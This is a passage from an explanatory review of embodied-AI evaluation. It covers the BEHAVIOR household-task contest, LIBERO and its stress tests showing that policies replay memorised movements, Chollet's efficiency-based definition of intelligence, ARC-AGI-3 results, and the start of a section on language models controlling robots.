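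The example of the paraplegic refutes any definition that requires present physical ability, because someone who can't make coffee may be brilliant. It is much weaker against the development claim, because most paraplegic people once walked and nearly all can use their hands, so they have plenty of experience controlling a body. Someone paralysed from birth would be a better counterexample, though Hall could still point to the inherited brain. Even Harnad allowed that his Total Turing Test might have a version for people with paralysis, but he doubted that anyone's intuitions would be reliable in that case.

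Hall's point about history restates Moravec's paradox. It doesn't show that the abilities that are hard to program are part of intelligence, because digestion is also hard to engineer and isn't part of intelligence.

He also conceded that the same mental machinery could come from something other than building a robot controller, answering "Certainly" when asked. He preferred robots because he thought they would expose gaps in researchers' knowledge fastest, and because a mind built in roughly the same order as a human one would be more likely to share human meanings. When readers complained that building robots would delay AI, he replied in Foresight Institute's *Robots* with pictures of more than a dozen existing robots.

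One of Hall's predictions has failed. He expected that a machine without human-like control of its hands would never be as fluent in English as a person, because the brain areas for language and for handling objects overlap. Language models have become fluent without controlling any hands.

### Mathematics without a body

Brooks writes that in 1948 Turing thought an embodied machine was the "sure" way to produce a thinking one. But Turing considered this approach too slow, and suggested starting with subjects that need little contact with the outside world, including games, cryptography and mathematics.

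By late 2026 AI had advanced furthest in subjects like these. Models without bodies had proved famous theorems and come close to perfect scores on some of the hardest benchmarks. According to Wu, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. These results refute the strongest form of the development claim, that a system needs its own body before it can reason at the highest human level. Results in experimental science are less decisive, because a model that proposes a new molecule usually depends on people or laboratory machines to make and test it.

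People with bodies wrote the training text, but if they can pass on the benefits of a body in writing, a machine doesn't need one of its own. Defenders of the claim that intelligence needs a body therefore have to name something that writing can't convey. Mathematical reasoning is no longer a plausible candidate, but the feel of a stiff jar lid still is.

Mathematics is also only one part of general intelligence, so these results don't prove that a system without a body can acquire the rest. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which resembles real office work. That is a poor result for a supposedly general system, but it is hard to attribute to the lack of a body, since the work happens on a computer. Wu thinks the model struggles with long processes and vague goals. A system might learn to handle those by living in a physical world or by getting more practice at office work.

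Some roboticists deny that language models are truly intelligent. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*, from Brown University's H2R lab, for example, calls them sophisticated "calculators" for words. If someone would say the same of a system that proves famous theorems, the disagreement is about how to define intelligence, and proving more theorems won't resolve it.

The evidence claim also holds, because a proof is not evidence of how a system would handle a pile of wet clothes. In October 2026 Robohub reported that no robot system could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, and that even folding remained difficult.

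## The BEHAVIOR Challenge: household tasks in simulation

In the Beijing study of childhood chores, each model chose commands from a menu and software moved the virtual body. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest that Stanford researchers launched in 2025, contestants' programs must control the wheels, torso, arms and grippers of a simulated robot as it does whole household jobs, such as cooking hot dogs or loading a car. The best score rose from 0.26 out of 1 in 2025 to 0.68 in 2026, when the list of tasks was twice as long. Contestants know the list months in advance, so the scores show how well programs can do on tasks they were prepared for.

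### What people want robots to do

The tasks come from a larger benchmark, *BEHAVIOR-1K*. To build it, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and WikiHow articles, then asked 1,461 people in the United States how much they would like a robot to do each one. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. The benchmark's 1,000 activities are the 909 people most wanted a robot to do, plus 91 from *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a smaller predecessor whose designers had picked the activities themselves.

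This makes the list a good guide to what a useful household robot should do, but a weaker guide to intelligence, because people want to hand over tedious chores, which don't necessarily require much thought.

The activities take place in 50 simulated scenes, including houses, gardens and offices, with more than 9,000 object models. The simulator, OmniGibson, models liquids and cloth as well as solid objects, and tracks whether things are hot, soaked or dirty. It simplifies cooking by, for example, turning dough into a pie once the oven is hot enough.

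In 2024 Li and colleagues tried standard learning algorithms on three of the activities. A program that learned by trial and error to move the joints directly never completed any of them. Another program, which chose among ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place", succeeded 42 to 77 percent of the time, but the simulator fixed an object to the gripper as soon as all the fingers touched it. When the researchers required a real grip, success fell to zero on all three activities. A score from a test with ready-made skills can therefore be poor evidence of whether a robot could do the job.

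### From a goal to a score

Members of the public wrote the goals as lists of conditions in a simple logical language. A condition might be that the food is cooked or that it is on a plate. The robot succeeds if the final scene meets all the conditions, however the objects are otherwise arranged.

The contest ranks entries by *Q-score*. For one run, this is the fraction of goal conditions the robot met. If a goal allows several solutions, the scorer uses the one the robot came closest to completing, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). The organisers average these scores across each task's runs and then across tasks.

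*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports how the system that came second in 2026 scored on the task of bringing in wood. The scores fit a goal with three conditions, such as one for each of three pieces of wood. A robot that brought in all three pieces would score 1, and one that left a piece outside would score 2/3. In one set of ten runs, the system completed the task nine times and met two of the three conditions once, so its Q-score for the task was (9 + 2/3) / 10, or 0.967. Its full success rate was 90 percent.

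The partial-credit score and the success rate can be much further apart. In the same set of runs, the system scored 0.70 for turning on a radio and 0.73 for sorting vegetables. It turned on the radio in seven runs out of ten but never finished sorting the vegetables. Partial credit helps researchers compare weak systems, which would otherwise nearly all score zero, but someone deciding whether to buy a robot would care more about how often it finishes a task.

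The score also leaves out anything that is not part of the goal. A robot that knocks over a lamp while carrying the wood loses no points if it still brings in the wood. The organisers record how far the robot travels and how long it takes, but neither affects the ranking.

### The 2025 winners

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) set 50 tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations of each, more than 1,200 hours in all, which human operators had recorded by teleoperation. Operators took 6.6 minutes per task on average, and contestants' robots were allowed twice the operators' average time.

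The Robot Learning Collective, a team of three independent researchers, won with a Q-score of 0.26. Its robot fully completed 12.4 percent of the held-out runs. A team from Nvidia came second with 0.25, and four of the 18 entries scored zero. The winners' scores varied widely between tasks. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) lists six long tasks on which they averaged 0.08 and the third-placed team scored zero.

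For the held-out tests, the organisers moved the relevant objects and changed the robot's starting position, but they added no new tasks or kinds of object. The winners, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), say in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that the required sequence of actions mostly stayed the same.

They started with π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that had cleaned unfamiliar homes. π0.5 normally takes a written instruction, but because the contest required "very limited generalization", they replaced the instruction with a separate code for each of the 50 tasks. Each code was a list of 2,048 numbers adjusted during training. To start the popcorn task, the program selected the popcorn code.

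The model also estimated which stage of the task it had reached. A robot holding a radio at the start of a task sees almost the same picture as one about to put the radio back at the end, so without a record of its progress it might do the wrong thing.

Another adjustment dealt with failed grasps. The demonstrations contained almost no examples of a robot missing an object and reopening its gripper, so a robot that missed would get stuck with its gripper shut. Larchenko and colleagues added a hand-written rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it never closed in the demonstrations. In a small trial on 13 tasks, this rule multiplied the Q-score by 2.2.

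The gripper rule may have mattered less as training improved. In *What Actually Matters?*, Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026) trained a later policy from the winners' model and tested it on all 100 tasks of the 2026 contest. With the rule switched off, the policy's Q-score was 0.03 lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. This result is not directly comparable with that of Larchenko and colleagues, who tested the rule on tasks where failed grasps were common.

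### A 51st task

The 2025 policy could not take in written requests, and it had no code for tasks outside its 50, such as freezing fruit. An engineer could have selected the code for freezing pies, but the robot would probably have looked for pies instead of fruit.

When the contest added freezing fruit in 2026, the team built a starting code for it by averaging the codes for similar tasks, including freezing pies and putting food away in the fridge. They then trained the policy on 200 demonstrations of each new task (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). The policy could build on its old skills, but engineers still had to prepare it for the new task.

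Within the list, though, practice on one task did help with others. In 2025 a policy trained on a single task did not try to recover from mistakes. The same design trained on all 50 tasks sometimes picked up objects it had dropped, although no demonstration showed a recovery. The 2026 policy recovered more often and more confidently. In one run it put the trash bin down too early, then placed the can straight into it instead of picking the bin up again. This is evidence of transfer between tasks, since the policy used familiar movements in a situation its training had not covered, but it does not show that the policy could work out what a new task requires.

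### A longer list and higher scores in 2026

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) kept the 50 old tasks, added 50 new ones and increased the number of scenes from three to seven. Contestants had 20,000 demonstrations, or 1,950 hours. The time limit fell from twice the operators' average to 1.5 times. The organisers ran the leading entries on 20 hidden layouts of each task, with these results:

| Rank | Team | Q-score | Runs fully completed |
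|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 3 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 5 | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 6 | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The North Star entered in 2025 as a Huawei team and came fourth with a score of 0.120. Its later winning system still left more than half of its runs unfinished.

Scores that teams measure on the public layouts warrant more caution. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.641 for the method behind Anyverse's entry, well above the entry's official score of 0.498. The paper appeared after the contest, so later improvements may explain some of the gap.

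The clearest figures on tailoring come from He and colleagues, who entered as IF1001. One model trained on all 100 tasks scored 0.434 and completed 21.3 percent of runs. Training an add-on for each of 17 groups of tasks raised the score to 0.494. They needed 17 groups because 17 of the tasks start in the same kitchen, and they wanted to separate tasks that look alike at the start. They also used separate add-ons for picking, placing, opening and closing, chose the best set-up for each task and adjusted the timing. With these changes, the system scored 0.613 and completed 40.9 percent of runs.

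Full completion therefore almost doubled between the shared model and the tailored system. Some of the tailoring applied across tasks. The add-on for opening things, for example, learned from every task that involved a door, lid or drawer. The official submission, a slightly more complicated version, scored 0.615 on the hidden layouts. It had evidently done more than memorise the public layouts, although every hidden layout belonged to a task it had trained on.

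The same system could do far more than it could do reliably. When He and colleagues took the best result for each layout from all their past trials, the Q-score rose to 0.891 and the success rate to 79.5 percent. Contest rules forbid submitting results chosen this way, and someone using a robot at home couldn't select only its best attempts either.

The 2025 winners used a single policy for all 100 tasks this time, and measured its Q-score at 0.392 on the public layouts. Their score on the 50 old tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, despite the shorter time limit. Longer training probably helped, but the team also fixed bugs and changed the model, so they could not tell how much each change contributed.

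The new policy did much worse on one task, cooking bacon, where its score fell from 0.757 to zero. In seven of the ten runs, the tray of bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in every demonstration. That change would hardly stop a person who had learned to cook bacon. The lower shelf can't fully explain the drop, though, because the policy also failed the other three runs.

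### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

For 14 of the 100 tasks, Larchenko and colleagues let OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra control the robot from start to finish. They had first tried using Astra only for short rescues when their own policy got stuck, but found no gain they could attribute to it. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, their policy took over again after each rescue and could not do the precise step.

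Astra had three tools. The first returned pictures from the robot's three cameras and a written description of the robot's position. The second converted each pixel into a location in space, and the third moved the robot towards a goal, such as a certain gripper position. Ordinary control software worked out the joint movements 30 times a second, so Astra did not have to control each motor. Astra had no sense of touch, so it judged from the pictures and finger positions whether a grasp had held.

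Before the test, Astra also received the instruction, the exact goal conditions and the human demonstrations, and practised in a training version of the task. It could save the scene before a difficult step, try the step, check which conditions it had met, and restore the scene if it failed. If it kept failing, it compared its own attempt with two or three demonstrations of that step. It then wrote instructions for later copies of itself. Larchenko and colleagues froze the conversation and notes, and started each test run with a fresh copy. During the test, Astra could no longer restore the scene or check the conditions. No one retrained the model at any point.

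Astra also had plenty of time, because the simulation paused whenever it was thinking. A typical run took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the events in the simulated house, and cost tens of dollars. This was within the rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), which allowed one second for each simulation step. A simulated second has 30 steps, so a robot could run up to 30 times slower than real time.

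Astra averaged 0.639 on the 14 tasks, compared with 0.108 for the team's policy. On installing smoke detectors, Astra scored 1.0 and the policy scored 0.10. The second-placed system, by He and colleagues, scored 0, 0 and 0.2 on that task in three rounds of tests with all its add-ons.

The 14 tasks favoured Astra, however. The team had it practise 27 tasks, then chose those where their policy was weak and Astra had done better in trials, or where the policy scored about zero and using Astra risked little. The gap of 0.531 therefore can't be extended to the other 86 tasks. Averaged over all 100 tasks, it would add about 0.07 (14 × 0.531 / 100) to the policy's 0.392. The actual submission scored 0.446 on the public layouts and came ninth. It included only 106 of Astra's 140 runs because the team ran out of time.

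Another experiment avoids this selection. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (He and colleagues, 2026), a joint study, tested the model on 12 robot benchmarks, including BEHAVIOR, where Astra also prepared from the demonstrations by writing notes and small programs for each task. The study reports that Astra fully completed 37 percent of the 100 tasks, with one run of each. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 28 to 47 percent. That range includes the second-placed system's 41.2 percent, although the layouts differed and the research team did its own scoring. Preparation and testing took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (units of text) per task, which would cost about $70 by the study's rule of thumb.

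### Tailoring and general ability

The contest clearly rewards tailoring a system to its fixed list of tasks. The 2025 winners removed their model's ability to follow instructions, which a real household robot would need. Preparing separately for groups of tasks also brought large gains for He and colleagues. These were sensible ways to win the contest, but they make the Q-score a narrow measure of ability.

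OpenAI had not built Astra to enter this contest, so its results are more than another example of tailoring. Astra learned to install the smoke detectors from demonstrations and its own practice, without changing its weights. The team's policy, trained on 200 demonstrations of each task, could rarely install them. This is evidence of physical adaptation, since the general model became competent at tasks that a specialised policy had failed to learn. With only its notes to help, Astra succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts at practised tasks in new training layouts over the last two days.

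But the team rebuilt Astra's tools several times in the ten days before the deadline, and thought the main improvements mattered more than the wording of its instructions. Astra also practised each task with a save button and an automatic check on its progress, neither of which a person has when learning to cook a brisket at home. The joint study found that what Astra learned from demonstrations transferred poorly to tasks they did not cover. Both ways of entering the contest therefore relied on knowing the task beforehand, though Astra could read a description of a new task and try it.

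BEHAVIOR-1K could support a much better test of adaptation. The contest uses only 100 of its 1,000 activities, and the other 900 already have written goals. Organisers could pick 20 of those 900 on the day of the test, supply no demonstrations and see which systems make any progress.

### What the simulator omits

BEHAVIOR-1K includes no activities that involve other people, because Li and colleagues thought realistic simulated humans were still too difficult. The robot therefore never has to avoid a child or respond when someone changes a request. The benchmark's 2024 version did not model errors in the robot's sensors or movements either. In the 2026 contest, Astra's location tool was never wrong by more than about a thousandth of a millimetre in 3,598 checks, which is far more accurate than a depth camera could be in a real kitchen. Unlike the simulated pan, a real one would also keep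 heating while Astra thought.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality on one task, collecting bottles and cups in a mock apartment and throwing them away. In a simulated copy of the apartment, a trained policy succeeded in about 40 percent of 50 runs. On the real robot, it failed all 26 times. When a person chose each step for the real robot, it succeeded in only about 22 percent of 27 runs, so poor decisions were not the only problem. Grasping, which the simulator had made easy, caused about 40 percent of the real robot's failures.

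That experiment used older methods, and newer designs have done better on real robots. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that the action model behind its BEHAVIOR results succeeded 58 percent of the time on 12 real tabletop tasks, compared with 27 percent for π0.5. The robot did not have to find its way around a house, so these trials did not test a large part of what the BEHAVIOR tasks require.

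Human operators also find the simulated robot awkward to control. When an operator failed a step while recording a demonstration, the simulator went back to the start of that step and the operator tried again, so the finished recordings look much smoother than the actual attempts were. Larchenko and colleagues noticed that many of the tasks their 2025 policy always failed contained one very precise step that even the operators seldom got right.

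Robots can already work faster than these operators. He and colleagues compared times on 60 tasks, using only runs in which their robot succeeded. The robot averaged 211 seconds with its fastest method, while the human demonstrations averaged 313. People working with their own hands would probably be much faster than either.

The demonstrations for the 2026 contest total about 19.5 hours per task. An adult would learn to make microwave popcorn in far less time, but has much more prior experience. A fairer comparison would give people who had never used the controls the same demonstrations and time limit as the robots, and count how many runs they finished.

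## LIBERO: high scores that did not carry over to changed tasks

Contestants in the BEHAVIOR Challenge know their tasks in advance, but the objects are in different positions during the test. LIBERO, the benchmark that developers of robot policies use most, changes even less between training and test. By 2026, leading policies succeeded in more than 95 percent of its trials. Some policies with similar scores failed nearly every time when researchers moved an object or asked for a different one.

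LIBERO appeared in 2023 as a tool for studying lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and applies knowledge from earlier tasks to later ones. It has 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, with 50 demonstrations of each. Its designers wanted to know whether robots transfer knowledge about objects, movements, or both.

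Most developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs) now use LIBERO more simply. They train a policy on the demonstrations for 40 of the tasks, then test it 50 times on each of the same 40, so no tasks are held out. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting score the field's "common currency" and points out that the instruction, objects, scenery and rule for success are the same in the test as in training. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice.

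### Scores near the ceiling

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models on LIBERO and found average scores between 96.5 and 98.1 percent. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0 percent for a single model. Scores this high leave little room for a better policy to stand out.

The score differences between the top models are also smaller than the effect of one setting. A VLA usually predicts a batch of movements at a time, and engineers choose how many the robot carries out before it looks again. It looks every quarter of a second if it carries out 5 movements, and every two and a half seconds if it carries out 50. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found that switching between the two changed the score of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 by 7 to 14 points, depending on the group of tasks. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* were less than two points apart.

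### What the stress tests changed

In October 2025 two groups published altered versions of LIBERO. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for three that had scored above 94 percent on the original LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT is a tuned version of an open-source VLA, π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and UniVLA is designed to work across different robots.

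| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Noise in the camera image | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

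Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. Some of the camera changes were fairly large, with the camera up to twice as far away as usual, but a person steering the arm by video would probably cope. A camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. When the main camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera scored 59.7 percent, and the version without one scored 16.8 percent.

The layout row combines two changes with different effects. Several policies scored almost as well when extra objects were added to the table, but much worse when the object they had to pick up was moved.

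*LIBERO-PRO* focuses on changes of that second kind. As Zhou and colleagues moved an object further from its usual place, the success rates of π0 and an older policy, OpenVLA, fell to zero. π0.5 also failed, but at about twice the distance. In another trial, a policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

The latest of these tests, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), focuses more on equipment faults. It subjected seven policies to 22 disturbances, including blurred pictures, delayed commands and false readings of the arm's position. Success rates fell from 79–97 percent to 40–63 percent, and blocking part of the camera's view reduced them the most. These results matter to anyone who wants to install a robot, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence, because people also fumble when they can't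 see properly or their hands respond late. The study did not test people for comparison.

### Replaying a recorded movement

A policy can score well on LIBERO by recognising a familiar scene and repeating the movement it learned for that scene. For example, if a policy has trained many times on a table where it always reaches left for the salad dressing, it can reach left when it sees that table, regardless of the instruction or which object is there.

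When Zhou and colleagues swapped the salad dressing for a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

Fei and colleagues got similar results by changing the instruction but not the scene. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of ten tasks, though it did much worse on long tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, with both on the table, success dropped almost to zero because the arm often still went for the soup. A policy can therefore look robust to rewording because it makes little use of the words. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes the same problem in a newer policy. When the task changed, the policy went back to the one it had trained on, whereas it failed on the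 original task because its grip slipped.

In the *LIBERO-MOR* tests, adding a distracting instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success almost to zero, so text can disrupt a policy even when the policy doesn't understand it. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is therefore too strong.

The best evidence for replay comes from a program that does nothing else. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, stored about 137,000 moments from the LIBERO demonstrations, each with the movements that followed it. During a test, the program finds the stored moments most like the current one and blends their movements, giving more weight to closer matches:

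next movements = w₁ × (movements after match 1) + w₂ × (movements after match 2) + …

The researchers did not train a policy, although they tuned settings such as the number of matches. The program succeeded 91.7 percent of the time, more often than three of the nine trained VLAs they tested. Without using the instruction, it still succeeded in about 65 percent of trials, so the scene and the arm's movements so far are often enough to identify the task.

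Grachev and colleagues also checked whether trained VLAs behave like the lookup program. They compared the VLAs' movements with a set of recorded demonstrations, then did the same for held-out human demonstrations. All eight VLAs they could check stayed closer to the recorded movements than the held-out demonstrations did. This fits the replay explanation, but copying is a sensible strategy on a test that repeats the training tasks, so the result doesn't show that the VLAs can only copy.

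The lookup program also makes LIBERO-Plus look less demanding. It scored 82.4 percent on a sample of 420 altered tasks, beating seven of the nine VLAs. A policy can evidently handle many changes in lighting, camera and background without understanding much about the task, as long as the right movements stay roughly the same.

### Newer policies

Policies have become much better at handling changes in how a scene looks. The best policy that Fei and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Plus in 2025 scored 69.6 percent. In September 2026 *MachEmbodied-U0* reported 82.5 percent, with no training on the altered tasks. In November *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.6 percent.

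CogACT2 is a small model, so its size does not explain its score. Before it was trained on any benchmark, it learned from 9,844 hours of robot demonstrations, as well as videos of people's hands and still photographs that software had turned into target movements. None of this material was tailored to LIBERO-Plus, so the result is good evidence that broad training, and not only practice for the test, helps a policy handle unfamiliar views.

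Training a model on the kinds of changes it will be tested on also helps, but less evenly. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra examples from altered scenes. Its score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with a changed starting pose.

Policies have improved much less on tasks that require different movements. The next table shows LIBERO-PRO results for π0 and two policies from September 2026. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports the scores for PatchWAM and π0, and *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports those for its own policy.

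| What changed | π0 | PatchWAM | HABILIS Brain 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, with the same meaning | 91% | 97% | 93% |
| Look of the object | 91% | 81% | 72% |
| Position of the object | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| The task itself | 0% | 5% | 21% |

Both newer policies still fail about 80 percent of the time or more when an object moves or the task changes. An average over the rows would hide these failures. PatchWAM averages 57.9 percent with the unaltered tasks included, and π0 averages 54.7 percent even though it scored zero on the two changes that best distinguish understanding from replay.

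The gap has therefore narrowed a lot for changes in appearance but only a little for changes in what the robot has to do. Even the changed tasks resemble the training tasks, since Zhou and colleagues built them from familiar objects and actions.

### Better tests and what they cost

One remedy is to set tasks that can't be solved by replay. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 42 simulated tasks in five groups: generalisation, memory, precision, long jobs and "Open", which tests whether a robot can follow open-ended instructions. In one memory task, the robot watches another arm put objects into a basket and then has to put them in again in the same order. A program that matches only the current picture to old pictures would have no record of that order.

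Organisers of tests like these have to keep writing new tasks if they want them to be unseen, because developers can collect demonstrations of a task once it is public. RoboDojo's organisers plan to keep updating its test cases. Organisers can also keep tasks secret, but then outsiders can't easily check whether the tasks are fair, and developers can still practise on similar ones.

Another remedy is to test on real robots. RoboDojo has 18 physical tasks on three kinds of robot, and developers can take part remotely. Its organisers standardise the lighting, the equipment and the way staff reset the scene, so that every policy faces the same conditions. RoboArena, a 2025 project, instead spreads its real-robot trials over many sites. Developers can't easily tune a policy to a dozen different rooms, so a good result across many sites is better evidence of how the policy will perform elsewhere.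 But differences in rooms, equipment and staff make it harder to repeat a result or to tell whether a failure was due to the policy or to a difficult room. Both approaches need people to put the objects back after each attempt, which a simulator does automatically.

The easiest change would be to report, next to each policy's score, how many demonstrations and how much practice, computing and adjustment by engineers it needed to become competent at the test. Two policies that scored 95 percent on LIBERO would look very different if one had needed 50 demonstrations per task and the other five. With only a tenth of the demonstrations, the lookup program's score fell from 91.7 to 77.4 percent.

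Manual adjustments belong in the total too. A hand-written rule for reopening the gripper, like the one the BEHAVIOR winners added in 2025, reflects what the engineers learned rather than what the policy learned. But an engineer's afternoon and a hundred demonstrations have no common unit. How to count general training is also unclear. CogACT2's 9,844 hours prepared it for many benchmarks at once, so counting all of them toward LIBERO-Plus would be unfair, but ignoring them would make the model appear to learn much faster than it does. Companies may also prefer not to publish the figures.

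### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, put this kind of accounting into a definition of intelligence in 2019. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skills. In simplified form:

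intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + practice)]

A task counts only if the system reaches a set level of skill at it. *Difficulty of generalising* is how far the test goes beyond what the system encountered during practice. It is close to zero if the solution learned during practice also works in the test. *Prior knowledge* is what the system brought to the task, and *practice* is the experience it gained on the task itself. Chollet defined these quantities in terms of information, and nobody can calculate them exactly for a real robot, so the formula is more useful for comparing tests than for producing a number.

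Even a score of 100 percent on LIBERO rates very low on this measure. The test tasks nearly repeat the training tasks, so the numerator is close to zero, and the 50 demonstrations of each task increase the denominator. Success on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks would rate higher because the movements learned in training no longer work.

An invented example shows how the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Two companies enter robots in a test with 40 published tasks. The organisers then reveal ten unseen tasks and allow two hours of practice on each, including all demonstrations and adjustments by engineers.

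| Invented figures | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Final score on the 40 published tasks | 96% | 81% |
| First attempts at the ten unseen tasks | 10% | 15% |
| Unseen tasks after two hours of practice on each | 20% | 65% |

Robot A has the higher final score, but Robot B does much better on the new tasks after two hours of practice. A is the better purchase for someone who wants the 40 published jobs done, and B is better for someone whose jobs will keep changing. B's result is also probably the better measure of physical adaptation. The test needs a time limit because, with a month and several thousand demonstrations, A's makers might get it to 95 percent on the new tasks as well.

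The table leaves out prior knowledge. Suppose B had trained on 10,000 hours of robot data before the contest and A on 100, and we use those hours as a stand-in for knowledge. If the required skill level is 60 percent, A gets no credit because it never reaches it. If the level is 20 percent, both robots qualify, and A is rated nearly 100 times more efficient because it started with so much less. A buyer would still want B, so it is probably better to report prior experience beside the two-hour score than to combine them into one number.

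### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 applies Chollet's idea to systems without bodies. It uses small, abstract, unfamiliar games in which the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". The score therefore depends on both whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed each level.

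The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported scores under 1 percent for the best models when the test came out. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July and 100 percent for GPT-6.2 in November. The 100 percent came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

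The adapted set-up keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations, whereas the standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI knew how much these differences mattered before it released GPT-6. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings switched on.

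Someone who suspects targeting can point out that the format had been public since March, so companies could build similar games and train on them. The set-up also accounted for much of the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapted set-up with no reasoning effort than on the standard one with maximum effort. TNW adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent on the adapted set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard one. If Sol's leaderboard score had also tripled, the fair comparison would have been with about 23 percent.

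As with LIBERO, high scores on the earlier ARC puzzles sometimes hid weaknesses that appeared when the task changed. In ARC Prize's results, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The first two tests are puzzles on a page, while the third requires the player to explore.

There is also good evidence that the gain is real. The games behind the main scores are not public. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers also report top scores for the earlier puzzles only on hidden tasks, to limit overfitting and leaks. A lookup table of old games would help little in a new game with different rules. The two settings contain no hints about any game, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Even on the standard set-up, the best models rose from under 1 percent to about 70 percent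 in eight months.

GPT-6 Astra also learned from less practice than people did. With the adapted set-up, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

Action counts cover only the practice part of Chollet's formula. They leave out Astra's training before its first move, which included far more text than any person has read. The result still shows much more than any LIBERO score has, because the model had to work out the rules of each new game for itself. Targeting and the set-up probably explain part of the rise, but Astra can learn an unfamiliar game quickly.

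One important way ARC-AGI-3 is easier than working in a kitchen is that its games follow fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A robot that grips a wet glass the same way twice may lift it the first time and drop it the second. ARC Prize calls the test's scope "tightly bounded". A physical counterpart would give a robot unfamiliar objects, no demonstrations and a limited number of attempts, then compare it with people who had never handled the objects either.

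## Language models in control of robots

Robots slip, drop things and fall over, unlike the players in ARC-AGI-3's games. During 2026 several groups connected general language models to robots to test whether the models could cope with these problems. The results range from complete failure to a perfect score, depending heavily on how the testers connected the models to the robots.

### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

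Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, compared several kinds of connection at Anthropic. They tested twelve language models on simulated bodies, including a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29 and an arm in a kitchen. They also steered a real four-legged robot around an office. The models controlled these bodies in four ways:

- *Direct control*: the model chooses every movement itself. With a legged robot, it sets the force at each joint, over and over.
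- *Code control*: the model writes a program that turns sensor readings into movements, and the program runs the robot.
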